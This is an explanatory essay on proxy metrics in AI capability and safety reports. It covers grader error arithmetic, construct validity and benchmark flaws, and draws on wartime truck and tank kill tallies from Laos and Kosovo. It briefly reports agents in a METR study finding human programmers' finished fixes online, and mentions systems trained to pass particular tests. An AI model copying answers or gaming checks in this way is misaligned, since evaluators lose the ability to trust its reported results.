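# Proxy metrics and automated counts in reports of AI capability and safety

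## What is a proxy count, and what does it mean to verify one?

A proxy count is a tally of easily recorded events that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe. Many published numbers about artificial intelligence are proxy counts. A developer may report the number of tests its system passed as evidence of how much useful work it can do, or the number of dangerous requests it refused as evidence that it is safe. Air forces used similar counts of trucks and tanks long before language models existed. Readers want to know the target quantity, and the proxy count can differ greatly from it even if nobody lies.

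People use proxies for good reasons. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that automated tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives low cost and scale as the attraction of an AI grader, a model that decides whether another system's output is right. A fixed rule also holds run 900 to the same standard as run 1, which a tired reviewer may not, and it can be applied to a million transcripts that nobody would read by hand. But more runs reduce only random error, so a test that wrongly passes one bad run in twenty will go on doing so however many runs there are.

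### From an event to a claim

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files on its own) to fix a bug in a piece of software. The agent changes some code and stops, and the bug is either gone or still there; this outcome is the event. The detector is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the changed code and compare the result with the expected one, and the signal is a pass. Under the counting rule, each pass counts as a "task resolved". A script adds up the passes over a thousand runs, and the developer turns this tally into a claim by writing that the system "resolves 14% of real software problems".

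The task itself can be faulty, before any detector is involved. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) in which agents serve airline customers. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that knew nothing about ticketing rules and returned nothing got credit for those tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

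The detector itself can make two kinds of error. A false positive counts a success that never happened. Zhu and colleagues note that unit tests can overlook unusual inputs, so a wrong fix can pass. A false negative misses a real success, and these errors can be just as large. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) ran a data-analysis agent on 153 numerical tasks and found, by reading the transcripts, that it had answered 72 correctly. A crude automatic grader counted only 19, because it took the last number in the output as the answer and the agent often ended with a numbered list of suggested next steps. A better method of locating the answer raised the count to 62, and adding an AI grader raised it to 70. None of these graders passed a wrong answer.

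In the same experiment, the success rate depends heavily on the counting rule. Before the researchers added a second prompt asking the agent for a bare number, their software could extract an answer on only 55 of the 153 tasks, and the strict grader with the better extraction method passed 17. The success rate is 11% if the other 98 tasks count as failures and 31% if they are left out. METR faced a different choice in its own study, where some agents had found the human programmer's finished fix on the internet. It excluded those runs, but a laxer rule would have counted the copied fixes as resolved tasks.

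Adding up results requires a counting unit. If an agent gets three tries at a task and passes on the last, that is one success in one task or one success in three runs, and a tally that mixes the two means very little. Small tallies also fluctuate by chance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

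The last error is overreach, such as claiming that a model "resolves real software problems" when all that was counted is whether its code passed the tests. Improving the tests won't fix this if tests are the wrong thing to count.

A verdict of "fail" doesn't show which step produced it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tries to identify the cause in 150 runs recorded as failures, all by agents that operate ordinary computer programs and websites. It sorts the runs into real agent failures, evaluator mistakes, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. Because the audit covers only recorded failures, it can estimate how many successes the benchmarks missed, but not how many failures they recorded as successes.

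Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that losses of valid signal compound across the stages of an evaluation. In his model, an evaluation that loses 30% of the valid signal in making the tasks, 20% in simulating the user and 25% in judging the output keeps at most 42% of it. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, which seems right because nobody has a unit for "valid signal" and errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. He is still right to warn that an evaluation can be fairly good at each stage and poor overall.

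### The arithmetic of 1,000 runs

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it counts, and specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves out. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happened, and it does not depend on the detector.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, a base rate of 10%, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity counts the successes. It correctly counts 95 of the 100 successes, but it also counts 45 of the 900 failures (5%). The total is 140, so the developer reports a success rate of 14% instead of 10%. About a third of the counted successes (45 of 140) are false.

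If the tasks were harder and only 10 of the 1,000 runs succeeded, the detector would on average count 9.5 of those successes and wrongly count 49.5 of the 990 failures, for a total of 59. The developer would report a success rate of nearly 6% when the true rate was 1%, and about five in six of the counted successes would be failures.

| True successes in 1,000 runs | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Tally | False share of the tally |
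|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 140 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |

The general rule is short:

reported share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 50%, this detector gives exactly the right total, although 25 of the successes it counts are false and it misses another 25. Above 50%, it undercounts. Lee and colleagues show that any detector's total is right when the base rate equals the false positive rate (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. In their example, a grader wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so the raw score overstates the accuracy of any system whose true accuracy is below 75%. Someone who knows both error rates can use the same equation in reverse to get from the measured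 14% back to the true 10%.

Counts of rare events are the least accurate because there are so many non-events to misjudge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on AI models that label forbidden posts on a platform, shows algebraically that the effect of false positives on the relative error grows as the false positive rate divided by the base rate, while missed events shift it only by a constant. This matters for claims about new capabilities, where true successes are often rare. False positives also distort comparisons. If an agent goes from 10 true successes to 100, a tenfold improvement, its tally goes from 59 to 140, which is only a bit more than double.

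A reader usually wants to know what share of the counted events are real. Doctors call this the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the population has the disease, 82% of positive results are real, but if 5% have it, the share falls to 19%.

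Medicine generally treats sensitivity and specificity as stable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends doing so "for all intents and purposes", though it notes that they can vary somewhat in practice. The assumption looks less safe for AI systems, judging by figures in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the automatic success checkers in robot simulations. LingBot-VA, a program that controls a simulated robot, originally scored 93.1%. When the auditors re-scored the same episodes, it got 90.0%, and none of its recorded failures turned out to be successes. The checker had therefore passed about 31% of the episodes that really failed (3.1 points out of 10). The same calculation gives roughly 10% for X-VLA, a weaker program on the same benchmark.

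The same checker had a specificity of about 69% for the robot program LingBot-VA and 90% for another, X-VLA. A likely reason is that the checker's faults are concentrated in particular tasks, and a strong program like LingBot-VA has few other failures for the checker to identify correctly. But because LingBot-VA fails so seldom, only 3.3% of its counted successes were false, against 6.2% for X-VLA. Anyone who quotes a detector's "accuracy" should therefore say which system, which tasks and which of these quantities they mean. These figures may change again if developers train a system to pass a particular test.

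### A perfect count of the wrong thing

Even if the detector makes no mistakes, so that exactly 100 runs pass the tests and the tally is 100, the count does not settle whether passing the tests amounts to useful work. That is a question of construct validity, which concerns whether the thing counted stands for the thing claimed. The idea comes from psychological testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 formulation, in which the question arises whenever someone reads a test as a measure of "some attribute or quality" that has no direct measurement. It arises for a test of mathematical reasoning because reasoning cannot be measured directly, as length can with a ruler.

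Bean and colleagues break the inference into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim is whatever someone says about the model's reasoning based on the result. The metric can score every answer correctly even if the word problems are a weak test of reasoning. Of the 445 articles in their review, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured the intended phenomenon. Most articles defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

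In a small 2025 study, METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The agent passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not accept any of them as they stood.

Four of those 15 had passed every test. In one of the four, the core function was wrong, so its pass was a false positive. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The poor documentation was not a detector error, because the detector did not check documentation. The passing submissions were still useful. METR estimated that they needed 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

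Four submissions from an old model are not enough to estimate a percentage for today's systems. The distinction still holds, though, and METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) revisits it with newer evidence, while stressing that benchmarks are still informative.

One way to check construct validity without reading transcripts is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks that both measure social bias should rank models in a similar order, and that order should differ from the one reasoning benchmarks give. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this test to 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. Across capability benchmarks generally, those with the same label agreed no better than those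 with different labels. If strong models are better at everything, even well-designed benchmarks for different skills will rank models similarly. But whatever the explanation, a high accuracy score on BBQ is poor evidence about bias in particular.

### Repeating, re-measuring and handing over

"Verified" can mean several things, some of which take little work to establish. The international vocabulary of metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines verification in its entry *2.44 verification* as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". The entry adds that not every verification is a validation. A tally can meet every requirement in its counting rule even if the rule is unsuitable for the claim the tally is meant to support.

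The developer can repeat the tally of 140 from the 1,000 runs by running the same tests on the same outputs. This will catch an addition error or a test that passes and fails at random. If the tests are stable, the tally will again be 140 and will still include the 45 false successes.

Having an outside team run the same tests does not help with those 45 either, because that team will also get 140. It does guard against invented or selectively reported results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the same set-up, and "replicated" when that team uses a different set-up. The older scheme, in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, had the two words the other way round, so readers need to check the date to know which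 meaning applies.

Only a different method can expose the detector's errors, such as reading the runs, using the repaired software, or checking for the event in some other way that doesn't rely on the tests. The check has to include runs the detector rejected, because the five missed successes are among those 860. In the robot study, the auditors' own tool for finding faulty verdicts had discarded about two-thirds of its 183 candidates, so two annotators reviewed a random 50 of the discards and found no real faults. Reading a random sample takes much less work than reading everything, and it can be enough to correct the whole count.

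Agreement between checkers is limited evidence that a measurement is correct. Caban gives the example of simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how some people speak, a panel of graders can agree perfectly about the resulting conversations and all be wrong about how the agent would serve those people. Repeated agreement shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning it gives the same answer each time, but a detector with a built-in fault can give the same wrong answer each time.

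Full independent verification means that people who do not gain from the result check it with a different method. Much careful work does not meet this standard. Zheng and Hsu checked their graders with a different method, a full reading of every transcript, but they had built the graders themselves. One annotator did all the labelling and could see the automatic grades during the first pass.

The human reading is also open to dispute. On one of their tasks, the agent reported a p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) of 0.006, while the answer key had 0.012. The values differed because the agent tested for an effect in one direction and the key allowed for both. Under any rule that sorts answers into right and wrong, the agent's answer counts as wrong, though another statistician might find its choice of test defensible.

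## How were truck kills on the Ho Chi Minh Trail counted, and how far were the counts wrong?

Zheng and Hsu could check their graders by reading every transcript, but the US Air Force had no comparable way to check its counts of trucks destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The trail was a network of jungle roads through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its war in the South. Air Force crews attacked mostly at night, often through haze and tree cover, and the wrecks lay in enemy territory. Nalty (2005) writes in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's own history of the campaign, that analysts had little more than tabulations of explosions to verify the damage.

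The bombing ran from late 1968 to the spring of 1972, in seven campaigns called Commando Hunt. Over the four dry seasons, when traffic was heaviest, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 46,000 trucks. Nobody has established the true number, but checks made at the time and estimates of how many trucks North Vietnam had suggest it was much lower.

### From a vibration to an air strike

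The Air Force called its system for finding trucks Igloo White. Aircraft dropped battery-powered sensors along the roads in strings, usually of three to six. Some carried microphones and hung in the trees by their parachutes. The most common type stuck in the ground like a dart and detected vibrations.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the network at some 20,000 sensors, but they can't all have been working at once, because the computers could handle only slightly more than 2,000, according to an official history from the time, *Igloo White, July 1968* (Caine, 1970). The figure is plausible as a total over several years, since the batteries ran down after a few weeks and aircraft planted nearly 3,400 sensors between April and September 1968 alone.

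The sensors' radios were too weak to reach the surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, in Thailand, so aircraft circling over Laos relayed the signals. At the centre, a unit called Task Force Alpha fed them into two IBM computers. Every five minutes the computers printed a sheet showing how many times each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes. If a technician had listened in through a microphone, a letter replaced the number: T for a truck, A for an aircraft, V for voices.

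An analyst then read the sheet and used the pattern of signals the computers had counted to estimate how many trucks were on the road, how fast they were going and in which direction. The analyst could do this because a moving truck sets off the sensors in a string one after another, at intervals that depend on its speed.

If the traffic looked worth attacking, the centre radioed an airborne command post, which could send aircraft. In November 1969 the Air Force added a more automatic method, Commando Bolt. The computer predicted when a convoy would reach a chosen point on the road, and jets used radio navigation to drop cluster bombs there. The sensors could not give a truck's exact position, so the bombs covered a wide area, and the crew might never see the truck.

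Many other things set off the sensors, including wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of the Air Force's history of the system in 1970 and 1971, describes a trial of a new sensor that detected the ignition of petrol engines. When operators listened to a microphone at random, they heard trucks 6% of the time. When they listened only after the ignition sensor beside it had gone off, they heard trucks 50% of the time. In the other half of those alarms they heard no truck, though some drivers may have switched off their engines by then.

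The counts seem to have been quite good for convoys on the road. Caine cites a Seventh Air Force study of November 1969 that compared the analysts' figures with sightings by forward air controllers, the pilots who looked for targets and directed strikes on them. The two were very close, with a slight overcount for large convoys. The Air force was checking its own system, but it used a different method to do so, and most of the kill claims were never checked that way.

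The North Vietnamese tried to spoil the signals. They drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees. The urine was presumably meant to fool a type of sensor that detected sweat and urine chemically. Nalty adds that once they knew roughly where a sensor had fallen, they could find and destroy it, or perhaps play a recording of truck noises near it. Captured infantrymen said that guides had told them to whisper and to cut firewood carefully rather than snap it. This suggests that some North Vietnamese thought the sensors were microphones, although many responded to vibration.

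A fake convoy inflates the count of movements and wastes bombs, but it adds to the count of kills only if a crew reports destroying a truck.

### Who counted the kills

The sensors were poorly suited to confirming truck kills. A truck had to be inside a sensor string when it was attacked, and the strings covered only 3.5% of the roads in Laos that trucks could use. The crew also had to coordinate the attack with Task Force Alpha. Even then, if the sensors went off just after a strike, an analyst could not easily tell whether they had picked up exploding bombs, exploding cargo or men running about. Task Force Alpha considered these readings, but according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* it never entered them in its database as confirmed damage.

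Reports of truck kills came mostly from the crews who had dropped the bombs or fired the guns, and from the air controllers who watched. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, remembered a strict counting rule: "if the thing didn't blow or burn", it was not a kill. He was certain that his people had destroyed the trucks they claimed. The rule is reasonable, but crews using it were counting fires and explosions, and from a plane at night it can be hard to tell a burning truck from burning fuel beside the road.

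The published tallies of "truck kills" also include trucks that were only damaged. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who served in an air control centre in early 1971, recalled claims of nearly 10,000 trucks killed and a similar number damaged, and called the numbers "impossible to prove".

Caine reports that in the 1968–69 dry season, sensors contributed in some way to about 25% of the trucks claimed as destroyed or damaged, and helped locate 15% of the trucks that aircraft struck. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published data do not include the sensors' share of the later, much larger tallies. The most productive aircraft, the AC-130 gunship, had its own infrared and low-light television and found most of its targets without help from the ground.

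One small trial tracked sensor signals through to reported truck kills. For ten days in January 1970, three observation planes carried receivers that picked up signals directly from two strings of sensors. The strings produced 31 sequences of signals that suggested trucks, and crews investigated 15 of them. They saw 31 trucks, attacked 13 and reported 11 destroyed. During the trial, the same kind of team also made 12 confirmed kills unrelated to the receivers. If the Air Force had kept records like these for the whole campaign, it could have judged how useful the sensors were.

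The crews must have missed some real kills too. By mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64% of the jet strikes under Commando Bolt, mainly because of the weather. On the night of 11 January, crews reported four fires and one silenced gun from 23 attacks. Photographs taken afterwards indicated 19 destroyed trucks, none of which were credited to the jets. Caine presents this as undercounting, and it probably was, although the photographs could not show who had hit the trucks. Two years later Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's deputy for operations, doubted anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had killed a single truck.

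### The tallies and the videotapes

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) gives another 10,000 for 1971–72, which brings the total to 46,000.

The first figure claimed for 1970–71 was 20,926 trucks. Revised criteria later lowered it by about 1,500, or 7%, to more than 19,000, without any change in what had happened to the trucks in Laos.

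The tallies also varied widely by type of aircraft. At the peak of the last campaign, AC-130 crews reported an average of 8.3 trucks per sortie and fighter crews 0.3. The gunship was surely better at destroying trucks, because it could circle over a road and had better sensors for finding them in the dark, but these advantages also helped its crew see more to report. A fighter pilot who bombed a map coordinate and flew home might have hit a truck and claimed nothing. The ratio of 28 to 1 therefore reflects both how well each aircraft destroyed trucks and how well its crew could observe the result, and nobody can separate the two from the tally alone.

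During the 1970–71 campaign, the Seventh Air Force tried to document at least some of its claims. AC-130s accounted for 12,741 of these, about 61%. Their crews recorded the pictures from their television or infrared sensors, and photo interpreters reviewed the tapes. The interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits.

If the taped hits were typical, the tapes support at most about 6,400 of the AC-130 claims, but they don't refute the rest. Fires and explosions tended to blind the cameras, so the picture was most likely to fail when a truck was burning and the crew had the best reason to claim a kill. Exploding shells could also blind the cameras, whether or not they had hit anything. Nalty notes that even a verified hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

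So the tapes give only a wide range for how far the counts were wrong. They also cover only what crews claimed, and could not show a truck that burned after the aircraft had left.

### Taking a percentage off

Officials who distrusted the tallies often reduced them. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee wrote that most US officials did not take the figures seriously, and that even Air Force officers generally discounted them by about 30%. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used a formula that cut pilots' claims by 75%. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested in 2005 that the Senate staff were actually referring to the agencies' cuts, but 30% and 75% are too far apart for that to be obvious.

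For 1970–71, a 30% discount reduces the count of 20,926 trucks to about 14,600, and a 75% discount reduces it to about 5,200. The first figure is nearly three times the second, and neither is based on checking any trucks, though both look more cautious than the original. The magazine calls the agencies' formula arbitrary, which seems fair, because no one can know that 75% of claims are false without checking some of them.

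Discounting every count by the same percentage also leaves the ratios between them unchanged. An AC-130 still looks 28 times as productive as a fighter, and 1970–71 still looks twice as successful as the year before. If gunship crews overclaimed more than fighter crews, or if everyone overclaimed more in bad weather, a single percentage would not correct for the difference. By the same arithmetic as in the 1,000 runs, a discount that is right for a month of heavy traffic would be too small for a month when the roads were nearly empty.

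The CIA claimed that its own "highly reliable sources", meaning agents in the enemy's ranks, refuted the Seventh Air Force's "numbers game". People on the ground with no stake in the tally could have verified it independently. But it is hard to give the claim much weight without knowing what the agents saw and how many trucks they counted, and CIA reports were not always accurate either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the operations side tended to claim too much and the intelligence side to validate too little.

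### More claims than trucks

The Senate staff pointed out that the Air Force's total of truck losses for the last year greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. General William Momyer later made the same objection. He had commanded the Seventh Air Force until mid-1968, so he had no part in the Commando Hunt tallies. He found it very difficult to assess the damage when claims were "exceeding the total truck inventory by a factor of two at times".

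An accurate tally for a whole season can exceed the number of trucks on any one day, because North Vietnam could replace trucks that were destroyed. Its mechanics could also repair a damaged truck, and another crew could then hit it and claim it again.

Still, the counts are hard to believe given the number of trucks in Laos itself. At the end of the 1970–71 season, Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating there at any given time. The season's count was about six times that, so crews would have had to hit the average truck six times in one dry season, or about once a month, while the traffic kept going. (Momyer's factor of two presumably refers to a larger fleet.)

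A better test takes replacements into account:

trucks lost = trucks at the start + trucks brought in − trucks at the end

The available figures are rough. Caine puts the fleet in Laos at about 1,300 trucks in 1968–69, so it had grown by about 2,000 by the spring of 1971. Nalty reports that North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. Even if all of them had gone to Laos, losses there could hardly have exceeded 16,000, unless North Vietnam also stripped the rest of the country of trucks.

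The claims for those three seasons come to about 36,000. Most of the remaining 20,000 would have to be trucks that were repaired, counted by more than one crew, or never hit. The equation doesn't show how many belong to each group. It also relies on American estimates of the fleet, which could themselves be badly wrong.

Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, defended the claims by comparing them with North Vietnam's truck imports. He found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He wrote that this did not prove the claims, but that it meant there was no gross discrepancy to discredit them at first sight.

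His argument is stronger than the critics' ridicule suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that North Vietnam imported 4,500 to 8,000 trucks a year during the campaigns, or 18,000 to 32,000 over four years. If about half of the 46,000 claims were for damaged trucks, as Gallacher recalled of early 1971, then the Air Force claimed to have destroyed about 23,000, which is within that range. But for the claim to be true, most of the trucks imported in those years would have to have been destroyed on the trail, at a time when the fleet there was growing.

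Nalty doubts that imports prove much either way. In 1971 North Vietnam ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had acquired from all countries the year before. It may have been replacing heavy losses, but Nalty thinks it was more likely preparing for the offensive it launched in March 1972, since 80% of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack. Its total imports also nearly tripled in 1971, far more than it needed to replace what it had lost or used up on the trail.

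Claims about anti-aircraft guns had the same problem. In 1969–70 the Seventh Air Force said it had destroyed or damaged 750 of them, effectively the enemy's whole active inventory in southern Laos. But it also estimated that the number in action rose by about 150 between November and April. For both figures to be right, North Vietnam would have had to bring in or repair some 900 guns in half a year, which Nalty considers unlikely.

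### How much got through?

Destroying trucks was never the purpose of the campaign. General David Jones, who had served at Seventh Air Force headquarters, said that "we could have been 100 percent successful and killed zero trucks". What mattered was whether supplies reached the troops in South Vietnam, and for this the Air Force had a second proxy, a model that tracked tons of cargo. It worked by subtraction:

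supplies arriving = supplies entering Laos − supplies destroyed − supplies used up on the way

For 1969–70, the Seventh Air Force estimated that 66,196 tons of supplies had started south, that air attacks had destroyed 31,954 tons, and that drivers, road crews and gunners had used 15,266 tons. That left 18,976 tons, or 28.6%, for the troops in the South.

The tonnage model used much of the same evidence as the truck counts, so it was not a good check on them. Its inputs were truck sightings, sensor data, crews' reports of trucks destroyed, and counts of fires and secondary explosions (the blasts that follow when a bomb sets off fuel or ammunition). Any overclaiming by crews could carry over into the tonnage, where it was harder to spot.

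The subtraction makes this worse, because the answer is what remains after two large guesses are subtracted. If air attacks really destroyed about 16,000 tons, half the model's figure, then nearly 35,000 tons would have arrived, and the share getting through would have been 53% instead of 29%.

In the spring of 1970 an interagency group met in Washington to review the method. Its members from the Defense Department, the CIA and the State Department objected to counting large numbers of separate items and converting them into tons, because both steps were "subject to large error". Partway through the season, for example, the Seventh Air Force had discovered that it had underestimated the cargo entering Laos by 38%, because it had not known about a new pipeline and some important sensors near one of the main mountain passes had failed early. Nalty notes that the Air Force found this mistake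 itself and corrected it in the final report.

Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, defended the model. He said in 1974 that his staff had combined intercepted communications, captured documents, Army reports and sensor data, and had tried to measure "every pound of supplies". A model that draws on several kinds of evidence should be more accurate than a count of explosions. But Keegan also said of the same two years that air power could impede only "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a model in which bombs destroyed nearly half the cargo a season later.

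The Seventh Air Force used essentially the same method again in 1970–71. It reported that 60,158 tons had entered Laos and that only 11.7% of this, about 7,000 tons, had got through. Later estimates of how much got through were much higher.

| Estimate | Period | Share of cargo that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force model | 1969–70 dry season | 28.6% |
| Seventh Air Force model | 1970–71 dry season | 11.7% |
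| Momyer, looking back | 1970–71 dry season | about 25% |
| Thayer, looking back | the campaign in general | more than two thirds |

Momyer's estimate is about twice as high as the 11.7%, and the two are directly comparable because both give the share of what entered the trail that reached the troops in South Vietnam over the same months. Thomas Thayer, who had headed an office that analysed the war for the Secretary of Defense, estimated that more than two thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield. He did not tie this estimate to a single season, so it can't show that the 11.7% for 1970–71 was wrong by a factor of six, though it is hard to see how both men's picture of the campaign could be right.

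The 88.3% of cargo outside the 11.7% was cargo that air attack had either destroyed or "forced the enemy to expend", so bombs did not destroy all of it. In the 1969–70 figures, which separate the two, air attack accounted for 48% of the cargo and consumption on the way for 23%.

Momyer still believed that the campaign had worked. He pointed to the spring of 1971, when the enemy made no concentrated attack in South Vietnam even though American troops were leaving and the South was vulnerable. This is a better kind of evidence than a truck count because it concerns what the bombing was supposed to achieve. But a Defense Department review group could not tell whether North Vietnam had held back because it was short of supplies or because it was stockpiling them until the Americans had gone. The group could conclude only that the bombing had destroyed some supplies and delayed others.

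On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, trucks and artillery. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked his analysts how so much equipment had got past the sensors. C. V. Sturdevant replied in May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He blamed the Air Force's assumption that the sensors covered the road network well enough, not the sensors themselves. They had covered only the roads the Air Force knew about, he explained, and much of the equipment had probably come at least part of the way on other roads.

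## What did inspectors find after other wartime tallies were announced?

NATO aircraft attacked the Yugoslav army in Kosovo in the spring of 1999. Unlike in Laos, where nobody could go and look at the trucks, inspectors reached the bombed sites within weeks of the last strike, but they still could not settle the count. A year later, the US Air Force was defending a figure of 93 tanks hit, while *Newsweek* was reporting 14.

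NATO bombed for 78 days to stop Serb forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. It sent no ground troops, and its pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of light guns and shoulder-fired missiles. The Serbs hid their tanks in woods and buildings and put out decoys.

### Six numbers for the same tanks

On 10 June 1999, as the bombing ended, General Henry Shelton, the most senior US officer, put the Serb losses at around 120 tanks. Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of "destroying" armoured vehicles. But *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), one of two reviews of the war by the research institute RAND, points out that the chart behind Shelton's figure did not show whether the tanks had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked.

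Lieutenant General Nebojsa Pavkovic, whose army had held Kosovo, answered on 16 June that he had lost 13 tanks. He also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. Lambeth (2001) puts the actual number at two in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, the other RAND review.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, then ordered a check. In July a team of about 35 people searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter for evidence left by the bombing. About 200 people under Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force combined the team's findings with pilots' reports, cockpit video, satellite pictures and interviews. Clark and Corley presented the result in September. The following May, *Newsweek* obtained the ground team's draft report and used its figures to accuse the Air Force of a cover-up.

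| Who counted | Tanks | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | about 120 | Unclear, though officials spoke of tanks destroyed |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | Tanks lost, by its own account |
| NATO pilots, during the war | 181 | Hits they reported |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | Reported hits with at least one other piece of evidence |
| Ground team, July 1999 | 26 | Wrecks still at the sites, including self-propelled guns |
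| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | The same wrecks, without the self-propelled guns |

A self-propelled gun is an artillery piece on tracks that looks much like a tank from the air. NATO counted both in one category. *Newsweek* compared NATO's 93 with the 14 tanks the team had found and left out the 12 self-propelled guns. The fair comparison is 93 with 26, which is still a large gap.

### From 181 claims to 93 hits

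The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* reported how NATO had sorted the pilots' 181 claims. Inspectors had found wrecks for 26, and other evidence supported 67. Another 19 were duplicates and nine were decoys. NATO could not confirm a hit for the remaining 60.

Rebecca Grant, an Air Force consultant on the campaign, wrote in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) that under the duplicate rule, assessors logged a reported vehicle hit as a repeated strike if it was within two nautical miles (3.7 km) of another strike. Two tanks in the same village could therefore count as one, but a damaged tank that its crew repaired and drove ten kilometres could still count twice.

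Decoys were harder to handle because the assessors could subtract only the ones somebody had recognised. The Serbs built dummy tanks from milk-carton material and angled wood-stove chimneys to look like gun barrels. Lambeth adds that some decoys held containers of water, which warmed in the sun and gave off heat like a vehicle. The assessors identified 25 decoys among 1,102 accepted strikes on targets of all kinds, but there may have been more.

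A claim counted as a success only if a second source supported it, such as cockpit video, photographs taken before and after a strike, reports from forward air controllers or findings on the ground. This was much better than taking a fixed percentage off every claim, as intelligence agencies had done with truck kills in Laos. But some sources confirm more than others. A photograph of a burnt tank shows that there was a tank and that something destroyed it, whereas a record of an explosion shows only that a bomb went off.

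NATO also used "successful strike" to mean only that a weapon was delivered on what appeared to be a valid target, with two sources to confirm it, as Nardulli and colleagues explain. The target did not have to be beyond repair. Corley's team classed only the 26 wrecks as "catastrophic kills", so even on NATO's own evidence the figure of 93 was never a count of tanks destroyed.

### *Newsweek*'s case

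John Barry, *Newsweek*'s national security correspondent, wrote in a letter to Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that 55% of the strikes NATO accepted had only one source besides the pilot's report. In just over 40% of those, that source was a bomb flash detected by an infrared satellite. If Barry was right, the only evidence for a little under a quarter of all accepted strikes was the pilot's report and a flash.

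Stephen Aubin, who had attacked the *Newsweek* story in Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), answered him in the same issue. Aubin accepted the 55% figure but said the second source in those cases was strong enough to "erase all doubt". He did not mention the flashes. Cockpit video might be that conclusive, but a flash can't be, because a bomb makes one whether it lands on a tank, a decoy or an empty field.

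Barry also objected to the artillery figures, and Aubin did not reply to this either. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery, and NATO's intelligence analysts estimated that at most 341 of these could be real. Corley's assessment counted 389 as hits. Barry added that the ground team had left out artillery positions because nobody could confirm that they had contained guns.

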